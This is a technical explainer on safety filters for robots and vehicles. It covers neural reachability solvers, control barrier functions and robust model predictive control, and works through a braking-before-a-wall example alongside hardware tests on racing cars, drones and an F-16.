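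In *Reachability Barrier Networks*, Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025) first tested a similar network on a car with three state variables, where they could compare it with a grid solution. The region common to both solutions made up about 97% of their combined area. They then trained a network for about seven hours on a nine-variable problem in which three cars had to avoid one another.

By late 2026, Feng, Sahin and colleagues had tested a solver on much larger problems, with up to 80 state variables, in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*. The best action usually lies at the limits of the actuators, so for each part of the action, their method compares the values that follow from the upper and the lower limit and picks the better one. This avoids calculating the gradient of V, which neural networks often get wrong near kinks. Training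 proceeds backwards through short time periods, and each finished period provides the starting values for the one before it.

The figure of 80 variables comes from a mathematical test system that separates into simple parts, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer for comparison. The network mislabelled about 2% of the states from which the system could not reach its target.

A more realistic test used a quadrotor with 13 state variables, which had to fly through a gap in a wall without exceeding its speed limits. The learned policy succeeded from only 4.8% of random starting states, mostly because gravity made failure unavoidable from the others. The network had labelled only 0.14% of the failed starts safe, but failures were so common that these made up roughly one in 30 of the states it labelled safe. With a slightly stricter threshold, a statistical test put the failure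 rate within the remaining safe set at 1% or less. The two earlier solvers in the comparison produced no safe set that passed this test.

In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) also worked backwards through time and reported results for a 13-variable quadrotor and a 40-variable test system. They proved that the exact version of their scheme converges to the true value function as its steps shrink, although the network only approximates that scheme. They also found that comparing the volumes of two safe sets can hide errors at the boundary, where the filter has to decide whether to intervene.

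A neural solution is exact only if its error is zero across the whole range of states (*ConDR*, 2026), so any guarantee needs a separate check. *ConDR* trains the network to overestimate the unsafe set.

### A filter on a small racing car

Feng and colleagues also used their solver to build a filter for a small radio-controlled racing car. The network's inputs included a 128 × 128-pixel overhead picture of the track and the car's speed, rate of turn, sideways slip and steering angle. The picture covered a larger area at higher speeds so it always showed enough of the road ahead. Another input set the size of the disturbance the filter had to withstand. During training, the simulated disturbances pushed the car sideways and weakened its controls.

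The researchers trained the network on 20 simulated tracks and tested it on familiar and new ones. To test the filter, they deliberately used a poorly tuned controller. Without the filter, the car crashed in 56% of runs on familiar tracks and 48% on new ones. With the filter, it did not crash in any of the 50 test runs, and it averaged more than 9 m/s, close to the maximum of 10 m/s.

They then adapted the network to smaller tracks and used it on a real car on a track that was not in the training data. The car first drove a slow lap to map the track. A laptop beside the track ran the controller and the filter and sent commands over Wi-Fi, with a total delay of about 50 milliseconds. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, the car travels about 7.5 cm in that time. The researchers relied on the disturbance setting to cover this delay and the differences between the real and simulated cars.

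Without the filter, a controller that followed the racing line at full speed hit the track boundary three times in the first lap. With the filter, the car completed ten laps without a collision, averaging 1.07 m/s. Ten laps at low speed are limited evidence, and the car relied on a motion-capture system for its position. Its own laser scanner updated only seven times per second, and position tracking with it failed at higher speeds.

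## How do control barrier functions correct an action?

A control barrier function, h(x), is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast h may fall and tightens that limit as h approaches zero, so the closer the system gets to the boundary, the more slowly it can approach it. This filter therefore starts earlier and acts more gently than the least restrictive filter, which does nothing until the system reaches the edge of the safe set and then makes the largest correction it can.

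### The barrier condition

The limit is

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which h changes when the system takes action u in state x. The function α can be any continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Designers often choose α(h) = kh, where the constant k, the gain, sets how quickly the system may approach the boundary. A function h is a valid control barrier function if at least one allowed action meets the condition at every state in the safe set.

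In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace the condition back to Nagumo's theorem, which restricts ḣ only on the boundary of the safe set. Some earlier barrier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set, which is far too strict. In the wall example, where h is the spare distance p − v²/10, a vehicle would have to brake fully whenever it was closing on the wall, even from a kilometre away. The newer condition allows h to fall quickly when h is large. It also rules out very little in principle. Ames and colleagues show that if some controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set with a smooth boundary, then some choice of α makes h satisfy the condition on that set.

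### Why the state stays inside

For α(h) = kh, the proof takes two lines. Multiply h by e^{kt} and differentiate:

d/dt (e^{kt} h) = e^{kt} (ḣ + kh) ≥ 0.

The product e^{kt}h therefore never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^{−kt}. If h starts at zero or more, it stays there.

For other choices of α, h stays nonnegative by the comparison principle, which compares h with a number y that starts at h(0) and follows ẏ = −α(y). Since α(0) = 0, y stops falling when it reaches zero. Whenever h and y are equal, h falls no faster than y, so h cannot drop below y. This argument requires the filtered action to change smoothly enough with the state for the motion to be well defined.

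If noise or a modelling error pushes the state slightly outside the set, −α(h) becomes positive and the condition requires h to rise. Ames and colleagues point out that the filter then drives the system back towards the set. This works only if the actuators can supply the extra force needed. A vehicle approaching the wall with negative spare distance is already braking as hard as it can, so no filter can return it to the set.

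### The quadratic program

The filter should apply the acceptable action closest to the proposed one. This is an easy calculation if the action enters the dynamics linearly, as forces and torques usually do:

ẋ = a(x) + B(x)u.

Here a(x) is the motion without any action, and B(x) determines how each part of the action changes it. By the chain rule,

ḣ = r(x) + c(x) · u, with r = ∇h · a and c = ∇h B.

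The number r is the rate at which h changes when the action is zero, and the list c gives the effect of one unit of each part of the action. At each instant, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_prop‖²

subject to r(x) + c(x) · u ≥ −α(h(x)) and u ∈ U.

The state is known, so r, c and α(h) are fixed and only u is unknown. If the action has two parts, such as thrust and steering torque, the actions that satisfy the barrier condition lie on one side of a straight line. The actuator limits usually form a rectangle. The overlap of the two regions is convex, which means a straight line between any two acceptable actions contains only acceptable actions. The squared distance is shaped like a bowl, so there is one nearest acceptable action and a solver can't get stuck in a false minimum.

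A problem with a squared objective and linear constraints like these is a quadratic program. Small quadratic programs take a fraction of a millisecond to a few milliseconds to solve. If the action entered the dynamics nonlinearly, the acceptable actions could form a curved region or several separate regions.

With one barrier and no actuator limits, the filter does not need a solver. Let

s = −α(h) − r − c · u_prop

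be the amount by which the proposed action falls short of the condition. Then

u = u_prop if s ≤ 0, and u = u_prop + s c / ‖c‖² if s > 0.

The correction points along c because that direction raises ḣ most for a given change in the action. Adding λc to the action raises ḣ by λ‖c‖², so λ = s/‖c‖² makes up the shortfall s exactly. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proves that this filter is continuous, which avoids the sudden jumps of a switching filter. The proof assumes that some action meets the condition with some margin.

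### Braking for the wall

In the wall example, r = −v and c = −v/5. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition for a closing vehicle becomes

u ≤ −5 + 5h/v.

Suppose the vehicle is 14 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the policy proposes to coast. The stopping distance is 10 m, so h is 4 m. Coasting would make h fall at 10 m/s, but the condition allows it to fall at no more than 4 m/s. The shortfall s is 6 and c is −2, so the correction is 6 × (−2)/4 = −3, and the filter brakes at 3 m/s².

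If the policy keeps proposing to coast, the braking increases to about 4 m/s² and then eases off, and the vehicle creeps over about the last 30 cm. The least restrictive filter would have let the vehicle coast for another 4 m and then braked at 5 m/s² until it stopped.

The gain k sets how early the filter acts. If a vehicle is coasting towards a wall at 10 m/s, the filter first corrects it 20 m from the wall when k is 1, 15 m when k is 2 and 11 m when k is 10. As k grows, the filter behaves more like the switching filter.

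The barrier is valid with the vehicle's real brakes because the right-hand side of the condition never falls below −5 while h is zero or more. When h is zero, the condition requires exactly full braking, which leaves no margin. The wall barrier therefore does not meet the stricter assumption behind the continuity proof, but the invariance proof still holds.

### When the action has no immediate effect

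A designer who hasn't worked out the stopping distance might choose the gap itself, h = p. Its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on the action. The barrier condition then becomes v ≤ p, which the filter can check but not immediately enforce, because braking changes the speed gradually.

*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) defines the relative degree of h as the number of times one must differentiate h before the action u appears. For h = p, the relative degree is two because the second derivative is −u. Limits on position usually have relative degree two when the actuators produce forces.

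The usual repair is a high-order barrier function, which applies the condition in stages. With unit gains, the first stage defines

ψ = ḣ + h = p − v.

If ψ stays at zero or more, then ḣ ≥ −h, and h stays at zero or more by the comparison argument. The second stage treats ψ as the barrier and requires ψ̇ ≥ −ψ. Since ψ̇ = −v − u, this gives

u ≤ p − 2v.

The action now appears in the constraint, so the filter can solve its quadratic program. The guarantee holds only if h and ψ are both zero or more in the starting state. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states this restriction for the general case.

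Ames and colleagues describe a simulated two-legged robot, DURUS, that uses this construction to walk over stepping stones. The filter keeps the swinging foot inside one imaginary circle and outside another, and the circles are placed so that the foot lands on the next stone. Both constraints limit the foot's position, while the motors set joint torques, so both have relative degree two.

### Checking a candidate against the actuators

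At 14 m and 10 m/s, the high-order condition gives u ≤ 14 − 20 = −6. The filter therefore requires braking of at least 6 m/s², but the vehicle can brake at only 5 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution. The state is still safe, since steady braking at about 3.6 m/s² would stop the vehicle at the wall. Both h and ψ are positive in this state, so checking the starting conditions doesn't detect the problem.

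Different gains can help. With a second gain of 1.5 instead of 1, the filter brakes a coasting vehicle at 4 m/s² from the same state and never has to brake harder than about 4.9 m/s² afterwards. But no gains work at every speed. With a first gain of k₁, the filter's safe set includes a vehicle closing at speed v with a gap of v/k₁, while the stopping distance is v²/10. Above 10/k₁ m/s, the stopping distance exceeds that gap. With k₁ = 1, for example, the set includes a vehicle closing at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 m, which needs 40 m to stop.

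The candidate becomes valid if something else keeps the speed at or below 5 m/s. With unit gains, the required braking is at most 2v − p. In the safe set p is at least v, so the required braking never exceeds v, which is at most 5.

*Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Tonkens and Herbert, 2022) distinguishes candidate barrier functions from valid ones. A candidate only needs the right sign inside and outside the set. A valid function must also leave an allowed action that meets the condition at every state in the set. Tonkens and Herbert call it a notorious challenge to find a valid function that is not too cautious under actuator limits.

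The relative degree identifies the derivative in which the action can appear, but *Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (2026) warns that there may still be no allowed action that meets the condition. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example of a candidate barrier function for which the action loses its influence on the second derivative in certain states, and no choice of the two α functions makes the candidate valid.

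Each further obstacle adds a linear constraint to the quadratic program, and these constraints can conflict, like the two aircraft safety systems described earlier.

### Allowing for disturbances

If a disturbance w can push the system, the filter can require the condition in the worst case:

min over w in W of ḣ(x, u, w) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The designer usually has to change h as well. Suppose a tailwind or slope can add up to 1 m/s² towards the wall. With h = p − v²/10, the worst-case condition would demand 6 m/s² of braking at the edge of the set. With the robust safe set from earlier, h = p − v²/8, it becomes

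u ≤ −5 + 4h/v,

which the brakes can always satisfy inside the set. At 14 m and 10 m/s, h is now 1.5 m and the filter brakes at 4.4 m/s² instead of 3.

A different approach accepts that the state may leave the set and limits how far it can go. Alan and colleagues use it for actuators that do not deliver exactly what the controller commands. Their condition, known as input-to-state safety, adds a safety term:

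ḣ(x, u) ≥ −kh + ‖c‖²/ε.

If the real action differs from the commanded one by at most δ, the error can lower ḣ by at most ‖c‖δ. The added term, ‖c‖²/ε, offsets all but at most εδ²/4 of this reduction. By the comparison argument, a system that starts in the safe set then keeps h at or above −εδ²/(4k). A smaller ε tightens this bound but makes the filter more conservative.

To reduce this caution, the designer can let ε grow with h, so that the extra term matters mainly near the boundary. Alan and colleagues compared a constant ε with a growing one on a simulated pendulum whose torque could be off by up to 0.75 N·m. Both guaranteed the same lower bound on h, about −0.1, but the growing ε let the pendulum come closer to the boundary. Without the added term, the pendulum left the safe set by a wide margin.

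Their theorem assumes that the actuators have no limits. In the wall example, the added term would require more than full braking at the edge of the safe set, so a designer would still need a smaller safe set. Errors in the measured state require a separate margin.

### Controllers that act in steps

The proof assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously, but a real controller measures the state, computes an action and holds it for a time step T. In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) note that meeting the barrier condition only at the moments of measurement is not enough for safety.

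In the wall example, this can fail when the vehicle is standing still 1 cm from the wall and its policy proposes full acceleration. Because v is zero, ḣ is zero for every action, so the filter accepts the proposal. In continuous time, the filter would correct the action as soon as the vehicle began to move. But if the filter holds the action for a tenth of a second, that acceleration would carry the vehicle 2.5 cm, so it hits the wall.

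Breeden and colleagues add a margin. Let M be a bound on how quickly ḣ can fall during a step. With h positive inside the safe set, their condition at each measurement x_k is

ḣ(x_k, u_k) ≥ −k h(x_k) + MT/2, with k ≤ 1/T.

To see why it works, consider a time τ after the measurement, with τ no longer than T. Then

h(τ) ≥ h(x_k) + ḣτ − Mτ²/2 ≥ (1 − kτ) h(x_k) + Mτ(T − τ)/2.

Both terms on the right are zero or more, so the state is safe throughout the step. A gain k above 1/T would let h fall fast enough to use up more than the remaining margin before the next correction. With steps of a tenth of a second, k can be at most 10.

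For the wall, ḣ falls fastest under full acceleration, which gives M = 10 m/s². With T = 0.1 seconds, the margin is 0.5 m/s, which raises the braking required at 10 m/s and 14 m from the wall from 3 to 3.25 m/s².

The tighter condition needs some slack in the barrier. Breeden and colleagues prove that an acceptable action always exists if three things hold:

- At every safe state, some allowed action achieves ḣ ≥ −Γh + m, for fixed positive numbers Γ and m.
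- The gain k lies between Γ and 1/T.
- The time step T is at most 2m/M.

The wall barrier has no such slack, because full braking at the edge only keeps h constant. A designer would have to use a smaller safe set or predict the next state and test it directly.

Older margins were much larger. Breeden and colleagues compared several on a simulated vehicle steering around an obstacle, with a time step of T = 0.1. Their condition effectively removed a strip 0.013 units wide from the edge of the safe set, while the best alternative removed 0.53. Cutting the time step to a tenth made their strip a hundred times narrower and the alternative's ten times narrower. In a further test, the vehicle got through a corridor 0.3 units wide with their condition but stopped in front of it with the others.

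*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) uses no derivatives. The filter predicts h at the end of the step and compares it with the present value, with a margin for the motion in between. The action affects the predicted value even when it does not appear in ḣ, so the designer doesn't need to work out the relative degree. The margin is necessary because a purely discrete-time design guarantees safety only at the sampling instants, as *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out. An acceptable action must still exist within the actuator limits. The predicted value also generally depends nonlinearly on the action, so the problem may no longer be a quadratic program.

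### Finding a barrier function

For simple systems, a designer can often find a barrier by hand. The spare distance in the wall example comes from the formula for stopping distance. For a car that follows another, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the car ahead, v is the follower's speed and τ is the minimum time gap. They demonstrated this barrier and one for lane keeping on small wheeled robots. The car-following barrier has relative degree one because it includes the speed. If the car ahead is stationary and the follower can brake at up to 5 m/s², the barrier is valid only up to a speed of 5τ, which is 10 m/s for a two-second gap.

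Small changes in the formula can matter. Alan and colleagues first consider an upright ellipse for the pendulum's safe set,

1 − θ²/a² − θ̇²/b²,

where θ is the angle, θ̇ its rate of change, and a and b are their largest permitted values. When θ̇ is zero, the torque has no immediate effect on this function, and at the largest angle the function fails their strict barrier condition. Subtracting θθ̇/(ab) tilts the ellipse. The set then excludes states in which the pendulum is near its largest angle and still moving outwards, and with a suitable gain the function is valid if the torque is unlimited. With limited torque, Wabersich and colleagues had to use a smaller ellipse of the same shape.

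Sum-of-squares programming automates the search for a barrier function when the system's dynamics are polynomials. A polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares is never negative, and a computer can check whether a polynomial can be written this way by solving a convex problem. The designer supplies the constraint set and a fallback policy, both in polynomial form. The program then looks for a polynomial h that is negative in every failure state and meets the barrier condition under the fallback policy at every state in the safe set, not just at sampled states.

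The unknown h is multiplied by other unknown polynomials, so the full problem is not convex. The program usually fixes some of the unknowns, solves for the rest and then swaps the two groups. Ames and colleagues cite this method's use for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. Fixing the degree of h in advance keeps the problem manageable but may produce a smaller safe set than necessary.

For more complicated machines, designers often start with a reduced-order model. They might find a barrier for a drone as if they could command its velocity directly, and leave a lower-level controller to track that velocity. They have to allow for the tracking error. Wabersich and colleagues still describe a principled method for finding barriers under actuator limits as an open research question.

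Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can provide a barrier when the system is small enough. The wall barrier is the value function from the previous section, and using it in the barrier condition makes the filter brake gradually instead of at the last moment. Tonkens and Herbert start the reachability computation from a hand-made candidate barrier. Each pass leaves the function at least as safe as before, and the result is a valid barrier. They tested the method only in simulation.

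Other designs calculate h during operation by simulating a fallback policy, or train a neural network to represent it.

### Tests on real machines

Alan and colleagues built a filter to keep a heavy truck without a trailer at a safe distance when the vehicle ahead braked hard. The filter kept the truck safe in simulation, but in the experiment the real brakes responded differently from the model, and the test ended in a collision. They measured the mismatch and added the input-to-state safety term. The new filter braked earlier and harder, and the truck kept a safe distance.

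In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) used a barrier to keep a piloted racing drone inside an invisible box at more than 100 km/h. All the calculations ran on a 10-gram microcontroller, which lacked the computing power for the quadratic program their barrier would have needed. The filter instead blended the pilot's command with that of a fallback controller, giving the fallback more weight as h approached zero. On a simulated pendulum, the blended filter was about ten times faster to evaluate than the quadratic program. The quadratic program allowed faster movement along the boundary but began to oscillate near it when they raised the gain, so a barrier does not always prevent chattering.

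*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a similar blended filter on a modified F-16. Over five flights in September 2024, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the aircraft passed all 14 test points. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then descend below 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between the two. The g-force did exceed its limit by a fraction of a g, because the aircraft responded to commands with a slight delay. The researchers' simplified model had predicted no overshoot.

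*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (late 2026) tested the quadratic program itself on a real quadrotor. It used a fourth-order barrier because the motors' torques first appear in the fourth derivative of position. The torques change the quadrotor's rate of rotation, which changes its tilt, then its velocity and finally its position. The filter ran on the onboard computer 250 times per second. In three flights, a model predictive controller, which plans a short way ahead at each step, tried to follow a straight line of about 5.5 m through an area with nine cylindrical obstacles, each 0.3 or 0.4 m in radius. The filter steered the quadrotor sideways around the obstacles in its path, and the quadrotor continued towards the goal. The sample was small, with all three flights along one route, and the quadrotor's state came from a motion-capture system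 240 times per second.

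## How does robust model predictive control test an action?

A predictive safety filter accepts an action if it can find a plan that begins with that action, breaks no constraint and ends in a set of states already known to be safe. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and control barrier functions normally need a description of the whole safe set before the machine starts. The predictive filter needs only a small part of that set, such as the states in which the machine is standing still, and computes during operation whether the machine can reach that part.

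The planning comes from model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller plans a short way ahead at every time step, applies the first action of the plan, and plans again from the new state. Robust MPC adds margins for disturbances.

### The optimisation problem

Suppose for now that there are no disturbances. At time step k the filter knows the state x_k and the proposed action u_prop. It chooses N actions, u₀ to u_{N−1}, and the states they lead to, x₁ to x_N, so as to

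minimise ‖u₀ − u_prop‖

subject to x₀ = x_k, x_N ∈ S_T and, for i = 0, …, N−1: x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), u_i ∈ U, x_i ∈ X.

Here N is the horizon, and S_T is the terminal set in which the plan must end. The filter applies u₀ and repeats the calculation at the next step. If some plan begins with u_prop, the minimum is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged.

Ordinary MPC minimises a cost that describes the task, such as the distance from a racing line summed over the whole plan, and the machine is meant to follow that plan closely. The filter's cost depends only on the first action. The remaining actions prove that an escape exists, and the machine may never carry them out. Wabersich and colleagues point out that the backup plan can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour the task requires. For example, every plan for a racing car might end in a full stop, although the car never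 stops during the race.

### Why there is always another plan

Once the filter finds a plan, it must be able to find one at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility, and it holds if the terminal set is itself a safe set.

Suppose the filter found a plan at step k and applied u₀. Without disturbances, the machine is now in the planned state x₁. The filter can write down a new plan without any search, by dropping the action it has used and adding one at the end:

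u₁, u₂, …, u_{N−1}, ū.

Here ū is an allowed action that keeps the state in S_T. The old actions lead through x₂, x₃, …, x_N, which all met the constraints in the old plan. Then ū leads from x_N to another state in S_T. The new sequence therefore satisfies every condition of the problem at step k+1. By induction, if a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step.

The states from which a plan exists therefore form a safe set. The filter tests only the machine's current state and never computes the set's boundary. In the general theorem's terms, the monitor checks whether a plan can begin with the proposed action, and the fallback is the rest of the previous plan.

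### Planning to stop at the wall

In the example of the vehicle and the wall, each step lasts 0.1 seconds. In one step under action u, the closing speed v changes by 0.1u and the gap shrinks by 0.1v + 0.005u. The terminal set contains the states in which the vehicle is stopped at or before the wall, and the horizon is 25 steps.

At 10 m/s and 10.5 m from the wall, the policy proposes to coast. After one step of coasting, the vehicle would be 9.5 m from the wall but would need 10 m to stop, so the filter can't find a safe plan that starts with coasting. The mildest first step that works is braking at about 2.5 m/s². This leaves the vehicle 9.51 m away at 9.75 m/s, and full braking from there, with a gentler final step, brings it to rest at the wall. The whole plan uses 21 of the 25 steps. If the policy keeps proposing to coast, the filter brakes fully from the second step because there is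 no spare distance.

With a horizon of 10 steps, the same filter is far more restrictive. Full braking removes 0.5 m/s per step, so ten steps remove at most 5 m/s. Above that speed, no plan can end at a standstill, so the problem has no solution even if the wall is a kilometre away. A vehicle that starts from rest under this filter can never exceed 4.5 m/s, because only nine steps remain for braking after the first action. With 25 steps, the limit is 12 m/s.

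A short horizon thus shrinks the safe set but does not make the filter unsafe, because the terminal condition ensures that the system can stay safe after the plan's N steps. Without that condition, a plan could avoid the wall for N steps and still lead to a crash later. This is why the simple look-ahead check described at the start missed crashes beyond its two seconds.

### Choosing the terminal set

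A larger terminal set can make up for a shorter horizon. Used alone, the cautious set p ≥ v²/5 from earlier requires 20 m at 10 m/s. As the terminal set of a ten-step plan, it requires only 12.5 m, because the vehicle can first brake fully for a second, which takes 7.5 m and halves its speed, and the set requires 5 m at 5 m/s. With 20 steps, the requirement falls to 10 m, the true minimum.

The simplest terminal set is a single state in which the machine can rest. Designers more often use a region around such a state in which a simple stabilising controller is known to work. Wabersich and colleagues list a safe path that repeats forever, such as an aircraft's holding circle, as one option for machines that cannot stop. In their pendulum example, the terminal set was an ellipse covering about 23% of the permitted combinations of angle and speed, as calculated from its formula. As they lengthened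 the plan from 2 steps of 0.05 seconds to 5 and then 20, the set of states with a valid plan grew towards the maximal safe set.

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) uses a weaker condition. Once the state enters the terminal set, a controller must be able to keep the machine within its constraints forever, but the state may leave the set again. For a pendulum that had to learn to swing up, the terminal set contained the states where the pendulum was within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and turning at no more than 30 degrees per second. The terminal controller applied no torque. A pendulum released from the edge of that region swings a little outside it but stays far from the forbidden angles.

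But the shifting proof then no longer works, because the action ū may not exist. Their filter therefore shortens the horizon. If it finds no plan of N steps, it looks for one of N−1 steps, which must exist because the unused part of the old plan is one. If it keeps finding no N-step plan, the horizon keeps shrinking until the machine reaches the terminal set, where the terminal controller takes over. The filter returns to the full horizon as soon as an N-step plan exists again.

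### Tubes and tightened constraints

Disturbances keep the machine from arriving exactly where the plan predicted. If the planned actions were fixed in advance, checking them against every possible sequence of disturbances would be safe but far too cautious, because errors would accumulate that the controller will actually measure and correct. Tube-based control accounts for these corrections by planning a path for an imaginary, undisturbed system and bounding how far the real one can stray from it under a fixed correction rule.

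A system with one state variable shows the calculation. Let the real state follow x⁺ = x + u + w, where the superscript marks the next step and the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in size. The planned state z follows z⁺ = z + u_plan. The controller applies the planned action plus a correction for half the deviation:

u = u_plan − 0.5(x − z).

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the deviation e = x − z:

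e⁺ = 0.5e + w.

Starting from zero, the deviation can reach at most 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three. It never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, because if |e| ≤ 0.2, then |e⁺| ≤ 0.1 + 0.1. The real state therefore stays within a tube of radius 0.2 around the planned path. If the real state must not exceed 1, the filter plans with a limit of 0.8. The correction can be as large as 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so if the actuator's limit is 1, the filter must also keep the planned actions within 0.9. Without the correction, the deviation could grow by 0.1 at every step and reach 1 after ten steps, leaving no room for the plan.

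In the wall example, the filter reserves 1 m/s² of braking to correct for the tailwind or slope. Stopping from 10 m/s then requires the robust stopping distance found earlier, 12.5 m, plus a small margin because each correction comes one step late. The planned stop also takes 25 steps instead of 20, so handling disturbances requires a longer horizon as well as a larger gap.

A filter that replans from the measured state at every step can tighten its limits gradually, because the deviation starts at zero. In the one-variable example, the limits along the plan are 1, 0.9, 0.85, 0.825 and so on towards 0.8. This schedule preserves recursive feasibility. If a disturbance of 0.1 pushes the state off the old plan, steering back towards that plan leaves a deviation of 0.1 × 0.5^i after i steps. Step i+1 of the old plan becomes step i of the new one, where the limit is looser by exactly 0.1 × 0.5^i.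 The corrected old plan therefore still satisfies the limits, provided that the terminal set leaves similar room for error.

Wabersich and Zeilinger apply this idea to nonlinear systems. They shrink the limits at step i by a fraction ε_i, where

ε₀ = 0,  ε_{i+1} = ε_i + ε(√ρ)^i.

The number ε reflects the size of the disturbance, and ρ reflects how quickly feedback can remove a deviation. With ε = 0.1 and √ρ = 0.5, the formula gives the limits above. The proof requires that a correction rule exist, but the filter never has to run it because it corrects deviations by planning again from the new state.

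The margins can take up much of the room within the limits when feedback corrects errors slowly. For the swinging pendulum, Wabersich and Zeilinger used ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99. With these values, the formula shrinks the limits by 38% at the end of a 20-step plan and would leave no room at all at the end of a 58-step plan. With disturbances, therefore, a longer horizon does not always enlarge the safe set. The theory did not supply these values. The theorem guarantees that for every tightening there is some model error small enough for the filter to tolerate, but it does not say how small, so they settled that by simulation. They estimated their error bound from data, and a later section discusses the chance that it is wrong.

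### When the solver fails or is late

The wall problem is easy to solve, but planning a car's path among obstacles is not. The car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and a solver that starts with plans for one side may never find those for the other. If it returns the worse plan, the filter changes the action more than necessary, but the car is still safe because the safety proof only requires the plan to be valid. The solver may also fail to find any plan when one exists, or still be running when the next action is due.

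In all these cases the filter can fall back on the previous plan, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm does when it finds no full-length plan. To do this, it must store each accepted plan and apply the next action from it. Repeating the last action instead can cause a collision. In the wall example, the filter braked at 2.5 m/s² for one step and had to brake fully from then on. If the solver hung and the brakes stayed at 2.5 m/s² for another tenth of a second, the vehicle would have 8.55 m left but need 9.03 m to stop, and it would hit the wall at about 2 m/s.

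The machine keeps moving while the solver works, so the plan has to start from the state predicted for the moment the solver finishes. The correction rule doesn't have to run on the machine as long as the solver keeps returning plans. If the solver stops and the machine has to replay stored actions, the rule must run whenever there are disturbances, because the stored actions alone don't steer the machine back towards the planned path.

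Disturbances larger than the assumed bound can push the machine into a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. In such cases, designers commonly let the filter violate the constraints, with a large penalty on each violation, so that it still returns an action, but the guarantee no longer holds.

### A policy that offers several manoeuvres

Jun and Joa's recent parking filter, for example, solves such a problem at every step. Each of the policy's four neural networks steers towards a different parking space. The filter uses its model of the car to predict the path each network would produce, and weights each path by how close its parking space is and how directly the car is facing it. The weighted paths define a probability distribution with four peaks. The filter finds the collision-free path with the highest probability, instead of the one closest to a single proposal.

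This matters when the policy's preferred manoeuvre is impossible. In half of the 100 test scenarios, a wall blocked the side that the policy initially preferred. A filter that kept as close as possible to the top-weighted path never collided, but it never parked in those 50 scenarios because the car stopped in front of the wall. The new filter switched to a space on the other side. Over all 100 scenarios, it parked in 98 with a one-second horizon and 99 with a two-second horizon. The single-path filter parked in none with the shorter horizon and 50 with the longer one. A third design, which filtered all four paths separately and picked the result with the highest reward, parked in none with the shorter horizon and 17 with the longer one.

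With the two-second horizon, the new filter took about 80 milliseconds per step on a desktop computer, which fits within the car's 100-millisecond control cycle. Filtering the four paths separately took 237 milliseconds in the blocked scenarios and 351 in the open ones.

Jun and Joa use no terminal set and state that their formulation does not guarantee recursive feasibility. The shifting argument still works for their simulated car because its speed equals the last command. Setting the final command to zero therefore makes any collision-free plan end at rest, and a car at rest among fixed obstacles is safe. A real car that needs several metres to stop would require an explicit terminal condition, as would moving obstacles.

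### Sampling plans instead of optimising them

Some filters use random sampling instead of a solver. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) predicts the state that follows the proposed action, then simulates hundreds of randomly drawn action sequences from there. Each sequence must end with the vehicle stopped. If at least one avoids every collision, the filter accepts the action and stores the best sequence. Otherwise it applies the next action of the stored sequence and adds "stay stopped" to the end, as in the shifting proof.

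Bad luck in the draw cannot make this filter unsafe if its model is correct. It can only cause a needless intervention, and the number of samples limits how needless. To ensure with confidence 1 − β that at most a fraction ε of the possible draws would have been safe when the filter intervenes, Park and colleagues require

n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

samples. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶ this gives 757. The bound is generous: if more than a tenth of all draws were safe, the chance of missing them 757 times in a row would be below 0.9⁷⁵⁷, or about 10⁻³⁵.

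The guarantee doesn't cover safe sequences that the sampling method rarely draws, so the method matters more than the number of samples. In a test with a robot among obstacles, one method spread its samples over several routes, while another concentrated them around a single route. With 757 samples, the filter intervened in 4,672 of the tested positions with the first method and 5,730 with the second. Taking ten times as many samples with the first method reduced its interventions only to 4,549. With the second method, the robot also got stuck before reaching its goal.

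Park and colleagues then simulated cars at a junction without traffic lights, driven by a neural network trained on recorded data. Without the filter, cars collided in 4 of 100 scenarios with three cars, 12 with four and 15 with five. With the filter there were no collisions, but it intervened in 8, 21 and 38 scenarios respectively, often when the cars would not have collided anyway. The horizon had to be 67 steps of 0.1 seconds, because a car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 1.5 m/s² needs 6.7 seconds to stop.

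### Simulating one backup policy

Another approach needs even less computation because it replaces the search with a single backup policy, such as full braking, that the designer fixes in advance. The filter simulates this policy to check whether the system would reach the terminal set safely. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three designs of this kind: model predictive shielding, backup control barrier functions and gatekeeper.

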